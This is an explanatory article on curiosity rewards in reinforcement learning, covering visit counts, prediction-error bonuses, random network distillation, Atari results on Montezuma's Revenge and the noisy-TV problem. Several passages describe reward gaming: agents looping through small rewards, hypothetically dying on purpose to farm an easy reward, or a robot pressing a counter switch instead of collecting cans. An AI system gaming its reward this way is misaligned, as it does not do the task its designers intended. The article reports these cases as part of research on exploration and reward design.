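# Intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning and the exploitation of reward-correlated observations

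## Sparse rewards, observations and the score on the screen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward for some of the results of its actions and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. This works well when rewards are frequent, but in many tasks they are so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to address this with intrinsic motivation, an extra reward for encountering something new or surprising, or for learning, whether or not the agent completes the task. This extra reward depends on what the agent observes, which often includes signs of its own success, such as a running score on a game screen.

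### The loop of observation, action and reward

Sutton and Barto give the usual formal account in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step t, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and uses it to select an action, Aₜ. One step later, the environment returns a numerical reward, Rₜ₊₁, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁. A run is therefore a sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃ and so on.

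The agent rarely gets the whole state. The Atari 2600, the games console used in much of this research, stores the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory, but an agent playing on it normally receives only a picture of the screen. The input an agent receives at each step is called its observation. A single picture can leave out important information, such as which way a ball is moving, so designers usually stack the last few pictures into one observation.

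The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, written π(a|o), which gives the probability that it takes action a after receiving observation o. The policy is usually implemented with a neural network. In some agents the network is trained to output these probabilities directly, while in others it is trained to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

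"Eventually" is the important word, because the agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. In most work later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. With γ = 0.99, a common setting in Atari work, a reward of 1 adds about 0.37 to the present return if it arrives a hundred steps from now, and less than 0.01 if it arrives five hundred steps from now.

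The agent receives observations and rewards through separate channels. Sutton and Barto reduce the reinforcement learning problem to three signals: actions, which express the agent's choices; states, which are the basis for those choices; and rewards, which define the goal. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines the two incoming signals with separate functions. The state and action determine the reward, while the action and new state determine how likely each observation is. This scheme allows the observation to include the reward but doesn't require it.

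### One score, two channels

Atari games include the score in the observation, because they display it on the screen. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that turned these games into a test bed, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a recent textbook, still presents it as a standard benchmark. At each step, the software accepts one of 18 joystick actions and returns a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and a reward, which is usually the change in score since the previous frame.

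Suppose an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, shoots a shark worth 20 points. The score now reaches the agent twice, as a number on the reward channel and as a few changed pixels in the observation, where the game has drawn new digits at the edge of the picture. These two signals can differ. When Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained DQN (deep Q-network), the agent presented in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, they cut every positive reward down to 1. A shark worth 20 points and a bonus worth hundreds therefore gave the agent the same reward but changed the digits on the screen by different amounts.

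DQN also uses observations and rewards differently. Its network takes only screen images as input, and the reward enters only into the error used to train the network. After training, removing the reward signal would not change how the agent plays, but covering the score on the screen might.

Researchers have given agents the reward, the on-screen score, both or neither. Mnih and colleagues gave their 2015 agent both the reward and the whole screen, scoreboard included, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had cropped the picture to roughly the playing area, so that earlier version received the reward but its input included little or none of the scoreboard. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, mention that their preprocessing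 also had the side effect of removing the visible score in most games, though the agent still received the reward.

The setup in which an agent sees a score but receives no reward comes from curiosity research. Burda and Edwards of OpenAI describe agents that received only the next observation from the environment. A change in score could affect such an agent only if the game displayed it and the change was hard to predict.

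In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) withheld both the game's reward and the on-screen score from their agent. The agent learned from recorded expert play and from a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons between short clips of play. They painted a black background over the score to "prevent inferring the reward from the score".

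Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the reward from the screen and then mapped which regions the predictions depended on. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the predictions depended mostly on the ball. In Seaquest, they depended on the score display and became noisy when the researchers removed it. The networks differed because Seaquest updates its score display on the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help with the prediction. The Seaquest network only had to detect that some pixels had changed, not read the numbers. A claim about how an Atari agent treats "the score" therefore means little unless we know what information about the score the agent received.

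### Why random exploration fails

An agent has to come across a reward before it can learn from it, and at first it can do little but act at random. This is enough in Seaquest, where random play averaged 108 points a game in tests by Bellemare and colleagues, so the agent has rewards to learn from almost at once.

A sparse reward is zero at nearly every step, so at first an agent has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a task has four possible actions at each step and gives a reward only for twelve correct choices in a row. An agent that picks at random gets each choice right with probability 1/4 and all twelve right with probability 1/4¹². On average it needs 4¹², or about 16.8 million, tries to succeed once, and a thirteenth choice would quadruple that. If every try runs all twelve steps, the agent takes about 200 million actions to get one reward.

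The agent also learns nothing from failed tries, because a try with eleven of the twelve choices correct gets the same zero reward as a try with none. If each correct choice gave a small reward, the agent could learn them one at a time, in about four tries each, or about 48 in all. Salimans and Chen (2018) note in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that when the first reward requires N precise actions, each with a fixed probability, the time a random agent needs grows exponentially with N.

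The standard example of sparse rewards is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches a pyramid for keys and jewels. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) counts three levels of 24 rooms each. To score at all, the player must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder to a key. Salimans and Chen treat the chance of reaching the key as the product of the chances of those five moves, and report that random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives a similar rate for the key and a rate of once in every few million steps for leaving the first room, which also requires going back and opening one of two doors.

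In the 2015 tests, DQN reached 0% of the human score on Montezuma's Revenge, its worst result on the 49 games. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, a DQN agent without an exploration bonus had seen two of the game's rooms after 50 million frames.

Bad luck in finding the key does not quite explain this. At one reward per half a million steps, 50 million frames of random play would contain about 25 keys if a step lasts four frames, or 100 if it lasts one. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* makes the related point that an agent stuck in the first room may have explored enough to reach the key occasionally, but learned too little from so few examples.

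Most of the difficulty still comes from the distance to the reward. Salimans and Chen showed this by starting their agent one jump from the key and moving the starting point back through a recorded human game as the agent improved. In a toy version of the problem, training time then grew with the square of the number of steps to the reward instead of exponentially, and in Montezuma's Revenge the agent scored 74,500 points. But the method needs a person who has already solved the task and a simulator that can restart from any moment.

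### Adding a reward of the agent's own

A designer could instead reward partial progress, with a few points for the ladder and a few more for the rope. Sutton and Barto advise against this in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them and still lose the game. Even a game's own score has this weakness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that in some games an agent can maximise its score by circling through a loop of small rewards while ignoring what human players would consider the main goal. The task reward is already a substitute for what the designer wants done, and each reward for a subgoal adds another.

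Intrinsic reward takes a different route. The designer computes it from the agent's own experience, for instance from how rarely the agent has met a screen like the present one or how badly it predicted it, with no reference to success. (The literature calls the task reward "extrinsic" by contrast.) The agent then learns from a weighted sum, here in the form that Hou and colleagues give:

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

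The weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the task reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks where the task reward is mostly, if not always, zero. As long as it stays at zero, any positive β favours the same behaviour, because only the intrinsic reward counts. The choice of β starts to matter when task reward appears. If the intrinsic reward averages 0.2 a step and β is 0.1, a hundred steps of looking at interesting things earn 2 points before discounting, twice as much as a key worth 1. A curiosity reward that a designer adds to help the agent find the task reward is called an exploration bonus, and an agent trained with such bonuses eventually completed the whole first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

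Intrinsic rewards give the scoreboard a second way to influence the agent. The Atari software takes the task reward from the console, so painting over the screen image would not affect it. The intrinsic reward, however, comes from the observation, which includes the score digits. Pathak and colleagues sort everything that can change an agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that affect it, and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as leaves moving in a breeze. They argue that a good curiosity reward should ignore the third group. A scoreboard fits this scheme badly because the agent's actions change the digits, which puts them in the first group, but in most games the digits have no effect on play.

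### Observations that carry information about the reward

A reward-correlated observation is a part of the observation that carries information about past or future task reward. This includes useful information such as the position of the ball in Breakout, which an agent ought to track. The troublesome cases are signs that accompany success but do not contribute to it. These signs have different causes, and what an agent would do to pursue one depends on its cause.

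A displayed score changes because a rewarded event has happened. When a shark dies, for example, that event produces both the reward and the new digits. Changing the digits directly would bring no reward, but the agent can't do that. It can raise the displayed score only by scoring points, so an agent that sought higher digits would still play for points.

Continued play advances both a level timer, like the one in Sonic the Hedgehog, and the agent's progress. In the agent's experience, high timer readings therefore correlate with being far into the level, although the timer doesn't help the agent get there. An agent seeking a high reading would only have to wait. Michaud and colleagues describe a similar case in driving. Pressing the brake pedal slows the car and lights an indicator on the dashboard. A system that learns its reward from watching human drivers may learn to reward braking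 when the light is on, even though the light isn't why people brake.

An agent can change some signals directly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans and earns a reward of 1 for each. Suppose the bin counts cans with a switch, the robot observes the count, and its arm can reach the switch. The robot can then raise the count without collecting a can. This raises the reward only if the designer computes the reward from the count. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent by definition, because it sets the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. A reward based on the count would break that assumption, because the robot could raise it by pressing the switch. The risk depends more on the actions available to the agent than on the signal. An Atari agent could change its score just as directly if it could write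 to the console's memory instead of moving a joystick.

Any such signal raises four separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. For example, a cook can rely on the kitchen clock without wanting to make it show a later time.

- Is the agent attracted to the signal? A curiosity reward can draw it to changing digits merely because they are new or hard to predict.
- Does it rely on the signal? The test is to hide or alter the digits and see whether its behaviour changes.
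- Does it pursue the signal? Only a situation in which the sign and the task come apart can show this, since until then both favour the same actions.
- Can it alter the signal and leave the task undone? That depends on the actions open to it, and whether it will use them is a further matter.

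## How curiosity rewards work and what they achieve in sparse-reward tasks

Whether changing score digits attract an agent depends on how the designer computes the curiosity reward. Some formulas reward what the agent has rarely seen, some reward what it predicts badly, and some reward only what it is still learning to predict. New digits could produce some reward under any of these formulas, but its size and duration would differ.

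The idea of curiosity rewards comes partly from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old on a playground, who keeps busy even though rewards such as a job and a house are decades away. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point to babies, who seem to explore without a goal and pick up skills they need later. Both groups use these examples to explain why they study curiosity, and don't test them.

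The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned curiosity into a numerical reward in two papers in 1991. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* credits one of them with rewarding errors in predicting what happens next, and the other with rewarding improvement in the predictions. When observations are random, as with television static, an agent can keep earning rewards for errors forever, even after its predictions stop improving. But improvement is much harder to measure, and most well-known results come from simpler measures of novelty or error.

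### Counting visits

The simplest curiosity reward needs only a tally. After each step the agent adds one to N(s), the number of times it has visited the present state s, and receives

r_intrinsic = 1/√N(s)

The first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The weight β then scales these amounts.

The square root comes from statistics. When someone estimates an average from N samples, the uncertainty of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent's idea of what an action brings could be most wrong. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* cites a method by Strehl and Littman (2008) that builds this into the value V of a state:

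V(x) = maxₐ [ R̂(x,a) + γ E[V(x′)] + β/√N(x,a) ]

The value of state x is the highest total, across the actions available there, of the estimated reward R̂, the discounted value of the state x′ that the agent expects to reach, and a bonus that depends on how often the agent has tried that action in x. Strehl and Littman proved a limit on how far such an agent falls short of the best possible behaviour.

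A bonus that shrinks faster loses this guarantee. With 1/N, the first, fourth and hundredth visits earn 1, 0.25 and 0.01. The bonuses for a state's first hundred visits total about 18.6 under the square-root rule and 5.2 under 1/N. Kolter and Ng (2009) proved that no bonus capped at a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too soon. In the 2016 experiments on 60 Atari games, the square-root bonus did better than no bonus after 200 million frames, while the 1/N bonus did poorly. The researchers suspected that its abrupt decline was the cause.

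### How a bonus reaches earlier actions

An agent receives the bonus for a new room only when it walks through the door, but it has to decide to go there many steps earlier. The bonus still counts toward the value of that earlier decision, discounted by the number of steps in between.

Suppose four squares, A, B, C and D, lead in a line to the door of a new room. The discount rate is 0.9, and the agent has crossed the squares so often that crossing them earns almost no curiosity bonus. Stepping from D through the door earns a bonus of 1. Stepping from C to D earns nothing by itself but puts the agent one step from the bonus, so it is worth 0.9. The step from B is worth 0.81 and the step from A 0.73.

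Suppose there is also an alcove beside A that the agent has visited nine times, so its bonus is 0.33, available immediately. At A, the agent prefers the distant room, which is worth 0.73 from there. At a count of four, the room's bonus is 0.5, which is worth 0.36 from A and still exceeds the alcove's. At a count of five, the room's bonus is 0.45, worth just under 0.33 from A, so the agent switches to the alcove without any signal that the room is finished.

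A learning agent acquires these values gradually. If it updates each estimate only from the next one along, the first trip through the door raises the value of the step from D, the second raises the value of the step from C, and the value of the step from A rises only on the fourth. By then the bonus has halved. "Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" (2016) describes this mismatch in its pseudo-count agent, whose measure of novelty adapted to a new picture much faster than the DQN agent learned the value of reaching it. The agent was therefore trained partly on the full sum of rewards that followed each action, which credits every earlier step at once. Without that change, the agent still explored far more than one with no bonus, but its performance quickly deteriorated.

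### Pseudo-counts

Counting visits to each exact screen image fails because an agent almost never sees the same image twice. In Seaquest, a familiar screen with one different score digit would have a count of zero. A useful count has to treat similar images as partly the same.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* gets one from a density model, a program that learns from past pictures and assigns each new picture a probability. Let ρ be the probability of a picture before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. If these were ordinary frequencies, a picture seen N̂ times among n̂ pictures would have

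ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

The pseudo-count depends on how much the model changes. If seeing a picture once more raises its probability from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 1.9 and 1/√N̂ is 0.72. If the probability rises only to 2.1%, the pseudo-count is about 20 and 1/√N̂ is 0.23, because the model had little left to learn from the picture.

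The researchers shrank each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. Their model predicted each pixel from a few of its neighbours and multiplied the probabilities to get a probability for the whole picture. This calculation treats a scoreboard the same way as the playing area, so unfamiliar digits lower the picture's probability if they still show up after the shrinking.

"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" tests pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. A scripted player alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up the screen for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, although the cars were in different places each time. The chicken crossed 1,285 times, but the pseudo-count reached only a fraction of that.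 This hardly matters for an exploration bonus as long as rarer events get lower counts.

In the Atari experiments, the bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01). Adding 0.01 caps the bonus at 0.5 for a completely new picture, where it would otherwise be infinite.

### Prediction error in a learned feature space

A second family of rewards uses a forward model, a network that receives the present observation and the agent's action and predicts the next observation. The agent earns more when the prediction is worse. Burda and colleagues write the general form as

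r_intrinsic = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

where x is the observation, a is the action and φ is whatever description of the observation the model predicts. This quantity is called surprisal. An outcome to which the model gave a probability of one half earns 0.7, and one to which it gave 1% earns 4.6. In practice most researchers use the squared difference between prediction and outcome, which amounts to the same thing if the model's uncertainty has a fixed bell shape.

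The choice of φ makes a large difference. If the model predicts raw pixels, small irrelevant details can dominate the error. Pathak and colleagues proposed the intrinsic curiosity module, which learns a description that leaves such details out. At each step it works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the current and next observations into lists of numbers called features, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁).
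2. An inverse model receives both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Errors in this guess train the encoder.
3. A forward model receives φ(sₜ) and the action aₜ and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁).
4. The agent receives the forward model's squared error as its reward, r_intrinsic = (η/2)‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², where η sets the scale.

If the forward model predicts features of (0.2, 0.9) and the outcome is (0.5, 0.5), the squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the reward is 0.125 when η is 1. The model then trains on the same error, so the same event yields a smaller reward next time.

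The inverse model trains the encoder to represent features that help predict the agent's action. Leaves blowing in the background don't help predict whether the agent moved left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. The encoder is more likely to represent score digits, because a jump in the score can be evidence of what the agent just did.

Burda and colleagues compared four choices of φ and said that good features should be compact, keep the important information, and stay stable, since changing features also change the reward for the same event. Raw pixels are stable and complete but far from compact, and they worked badly in every environment. Inverse-model features are compact, but they shift as the encoder learns and may omit important things that the agent can't immediately affect. An untrained encoder with random weights worked surprisingly well. Its features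 are perfectly stable, and Atari images seem simple enough for them to keep the important information.

### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* takes the random encoder further and drops the prediction of the future altogether. The method, usually shortened to RND, uses two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network f̂ trains on the observations the agent meets and tries to reproduce the target's output. The reward is its squared error:

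r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor has trained many times on pictures like those of the first room, so its output closely matches the target's and the reward is small. When a picture is unlike anything in its training, the two networks' outputs differ and the reward is large. The error roughly indicates how many similar pictures the predictor has trained on, without a tally or a density model.

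This reward would be useless if the predictor learned to copy the target on every input. The researchers tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, mixed in varying numbers of examples of another digit, and measured the error on new examples of that second digit. The error fell steadily as the number of training examples of the second digit rose, so the predictor had learned to match the target on the kinds of image it had seen, but not in general.

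RND also stops counting future task reward when a game ends, but continues counting future curiosity reward into the next game. The researchers explain this with a player called Alice, who tries a difficult jump to reach what may be a secret room. If "game over" cut off all future curiosity reward, she would be too cautious to try, even though dying only means replaying the dull opening. Counting task reward across games would be a mistake, because an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

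The network combines the two streams by estimating each return separately and adding the estimates. This also allows each stream to have its own discount factor. Raising the factor for the task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved results in Montezuma's Revenge. At the higher factor, a reward a hundred steps away keeps 90% of its value instead of 37%. Raising the factor for the curiosity reward as well made results worse.

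In RND, the size of the error depends partly on the random target, so two equally unfamiliar pictures can receive different bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to reduce such inconsistencies by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which also makes it possible to analyze mathematically how the bonus converges. That analysis treats the distributions for different states as independent, but in practice a neural network produces them, and similar states may get similar distributions.

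### Learning progress and information gain

Schmidhuber's other idea was to pay for improvement. If eₙ is the agent's error about some event after n pieces of information, its learning progress from the next piece is

eₙ − eₙ₊₁

When the reward is the drop in prediction error, an agent whose error falls from 0.8 to 0.5 receives a reward of 0.3. An agent watching static gets no reward if its error stays at 0.8, however surprising each picture is.

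Information gain measures the same kind of change in terms of beliefs. The agent holds several hypotheses, each with a probability, and updates them after an observation. Its reward is the distance between the new probabilities and the old ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

r_intrinsic = Σ p_new · log(p_new / p_old)

An agent pulls a lever that either always opens a door or opens it half the time, and initially assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. If the door opens, the probability of "always" rises to 2/3, and the agent gains about 0.08 bits of information. If the door stays shut, "always" is impossible and the agent gains a full bit. Further pulls then give no reward for information gain, but they would still give a reward for prediction error because the agent can't predict whether the door will open.

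Information gain is hard to compute for a neural network with a vast number of possible settings. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* approximates it with prediction gain, log ρ′ − log ρ, and proves that information gain is never larger than prediction gain, and that prediction gain is never larger than either 1/N̂ or 1/√N̂. For the picture whose probability rose from 2% to 3%, prediction gain is 0.41, 1/N̂ is 0.52 and 1/√N̂ is 0.72. Counting and learning are therefore closely related, at least when the agent learns a density model, because the model has little left to learn from a picture with a high count. The proof also suggests that an agent rewarded only for its immediate information gain will explore too little, for the same reason that 1/N fails.

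### Mazes with a single reward

The clearest demonstrations come from mazes in which the only task reward is at the end. Pathak and colleagues used nine rooms joined by corridors in VizDoom, a research version of the 3D game Doom. The agent had four actions (forward, left, right and no action) and earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest within 2,100 steps. They varied the difficulty by moving the starting point, so that the best route took about 270 steps in the "sparse" version and about 350 in the "very sparse" version.

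In the sparse version, a standard learning method called A3C never reached the vest without curiosity and reached it every time with the intrinsic curiosity module. A version that predicted pixels also succeeded. In the very sparse version, plain A3C and pixel prediction failed in all three of their runs, while the full module reached a perfect score in two of three (reported as 66%). Agents that received random numbers instead of the curiosity reward never found the vest, even when the numbers were drawn from several different distributions, so adding just any extra reward is not enough.

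The same study compared its curiosity module with VIME, which rewards an approximation of information gain about how the environment works. In the sparse version, VIME averaged 46.1% and the curiosity module averaged 100%. These results are hard to compare directly because VIME used a different learning method, TRPO, which reached 26% without curiosity, and another group produced the VIME and TRPO figures.

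Burda and colleagues built a similar nine-room maze in the Unity game engine. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

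Their results on Atari were much weaker. They added a curiosity reward with a weight of 0.01 in five sparse-reward games and trained three agents per setting for 100 million frames. The average score rose in four games, including Montezuma's Revenge, from 1,783 to 2,505, but fell in Private Eye from 5,020 to 3,037. In Venture it rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, which is what one successful run out of three would produce. The researchers had not tuned the weight and saw no large difference overall.

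### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, researchers judged exploration methods mainly by their scores in Montezuma's Revenge. In 2016, the agent with pseudo-counts explored 15 rooms, compared with two without them. Its average score was 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, with one run consistently reaching 6,600. OpenAI later put the average at around 3,700.

The learning method mattered as much as the bonus. When the same researchers added pseudo-counts to A3C, the agent's average score after 200 million frames was 1,127 if it could continue after losing a life, but only 143 if training treated each lost life as the end of a game.

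The 2018 RND experiments test the bonus itself better, because they include the same learning method, PPO, with and without it. Most runs used 128 parallel copies of the game and 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The final averages on six hard games were as follows.

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
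| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in three games and little or none in the other three. An otherwise identical agent that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation scored only 400 in Montezuma's Revenge, less than PPO alone, because it found a source of randomness and stayed with it.

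Two larger figures, an average of about 10,000 and a best score of 17,500, often appear together but come from separate experiments. OpenAI reports the average over nine runs with 1,024 copies of the game, and each run found between 20 and 22 of the 24 rooms. The best score came from a longer experiment with 32 copies, where the average was 7,570. One run out of ten found all 24 rooms and passed the first level.

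The bonus rose at events that a human player would also find notable. In one recorded game it jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object, and it was highest when the agent took a torch it had never held before. But RND couldn't plan over long stretches. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the last room lies behind two of the doors. So the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The curiosity reward for saving keys was too small and too distant to outweigh that immediate reward, so the agent found the solution only by accident.

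*Go-Explore* (2019) surpassed these scores, averaging 43,763 without special knowledge of the game, compared with around 11,500 for the best earlier methods. It keeps a record of places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there, rather than relying on a bonus to lead the agent back. It then trains a policy to imitate the best routes, so that the policy can cope with small disturbances. When the researchers added some easily supplied knowledge of the game, the average rose to 666,474, and the best run passed 1,441 levels.

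*First return, then explore* (2020) describes a later version that beat the human record of 1.2 million points. The researchers first had to correct the reward, because the game's score counter rolls over when it passes a million and the Atari software counted the drop as a reward of minus one million. An agent trained on that signal would have learned to avoid passing a million points.

### Whether bonuses help in other games

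A method can do well in Montezuma's Revenge because researchers have spent years tuning methods to that game. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested this by pairing every bonus with the same learning method, Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. The bonuses were RND, the intrinsic curiosity module, and pseudo-counts from two density models. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but occasionally picks one at random. They trained each agent five times, for 200 million frames each time.

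In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, well above the ε-greedy baseline, while the curiosity module scored only slightly above it. Because RND did no better than the pseudo-counts from 2016, much of the apparent progress between the two may have come from better learning methods and about twenty times as much data.

The advantage disappeared in the six other games with sparse rewards. There was no visible difference there between the bonuses and ε-greedy, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy was clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by about as much. After 50 million frames, pseudo-counts had raised the Seaquest score from 4,916 to 19,228 but cut Robotank from 62 to 5, and RND had cut Chopper Command from 6,438 to 2,087. In the 2016 results, adding pseudo-counts to A3C had already reduced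 its score in Up 'n Down from 34,363 to 8,706.

Taïga and colleagues then tested two obvious defences of the bonuses. They had chosen the settings to suit Montezuma's Revenge, so they tuned pseudo-counts and RND again on five easier games. Scores on those five improved, but the overall result stayed the same. They also extended training to a billion frames, in case exploration needed more time. On the hard games, no method benefited from the longer training except RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

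Their explanation is that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of a bonus. It stores past experience and replays the most informative moments more often, so an agent that finds a rare reward by chance can learn from it many times without a bonus to lead it back there. This is plausible for games where random play occasionally succeeds, but it can't apply to a maze in which the agent never reaches the goal, because there is no reward to replay. It also fits the RND results, where the bonus made the largest difference in games that PPO alone had barely begun to solve. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that bonuses improve exploration in general, but not the narrower claim that they help when an agent would otherwise find almost no reward.

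The most substantial reply is to let the agent decide how much curiosity each game needs. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a common Atari test set. It inherits its curiosity reward from an earlier agent, Never Give Up:

r_intrinsic = r_episodic · min{max{α, 1}, L}

The first factor is high when the current observation differs from those earlier in the same game, and it fades quickly as the game goes on. The second, α, comes from RND and fades slowly over the whole of training. The limits keep α between 1 and L = 5. The agent therefore still gets some reward for reaching a place that is new in this game but familiar from earlier ones, and can get up to five times as much for a place it has never seen.

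Agent57 learns 32 policies, each with its own curiosity weight β and discount rate γ. Before each game, a controller chooses a policy, usually one with the highest recent game scores, but occasionally tries others. In H.E.R.O., the controller generally chose policies with a high curiosity weight throughout. In Gravitar and three other games, it began with exploratory policies and later shifted towards ones focused on the score. A fixed curiosity weight, like those Taïga and colleagues tested, can't be adjusted in this way.

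The study's comparisons still support part of the criticism. An agent with a similar controller but no curiosity reward beat the human benchmark on 54 of the 57 games, and its average and median scores across all games were higher than Agent57's. Curiosity seems to have helped mainly in the few games where the other agents learned almost nothing, and to have lowered scores elsewhere.

Agent57 also needed a great deal of experience. It passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, then on hard exploration games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, and finally on Skiing after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play for a person. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a successor that needed less experience. In Asterix, Agent57 scored 2,778 after a billion frames and 763,477 after 90 billion, while MEME reached 861,781 after 200 million.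 The reduction varied by game. In Alien, MEME scored 83,684 after a billion frames, while Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion and 252,890 after 90 billion.

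## Surprise without learning: the noisy-TV problem

A curiosity reward should fade as the agent learns about its environment. If the reward is prediction error, it fades only where the agent can learn to predict, and some events stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them. An agent rewarded for surprise may therefore keep watching something random and collecting reward without learning anything. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that watches static on a television.

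### Uncertainty that experience can and cannot remove

An agent may fail to predict an observation because it knows too little (epistemic uncertainty) or because the observation is random (aleatoric uncertainty). More experience reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

Many observations involve some of each, and information theory can separate them. If o is the next observation and θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works, then

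H(o) = I(o; θ) + H(o | θ)

H(o) is the entropy, or expected surprise, of the observation o. I(o; θ) is the information about θ that the agent can expect to gain from o, and H(o | θ) is the expected surprise that would remain if the agent already knew θ.

The lever from the previous section either always opens a door or opens it half the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The door opens on the first pull with probability 3/4, so the expected surprise is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits are information about which kind of lever it is. The other 0.5 bits are due to chance, because the lever has a 1/2 probability of being the random kind, for which each pull has 1 bit of expected surprise. If the lever is random, then after many pulls the expected information falls almost to zero, while the expected surprise rises to 1 bit per pull.

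Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that bonuses for information gain converge to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment works. Bonuses for prediction error don't have this guarantee.

A score display can involve both kinds of uncertainty. If every shark is worth 20 points, an agent can learn what the digits will show after the next hit. If a game awarded bonuses of random size, part of each change would stay unpredictable.

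### Why randomness pays forever

Suppose an agent receives the surprisal of each observation, −log p(o), and has a perfect model, so that its probabilities are the true ones. Its average reward is then

Σ p(o) · (−log p(o)) = H(o)

which is the entropy of the next observation. As Burda and colleagues point out, such an agent will seek out whatever has the highest entropy. Better learning can't help, since the model is already perfect.

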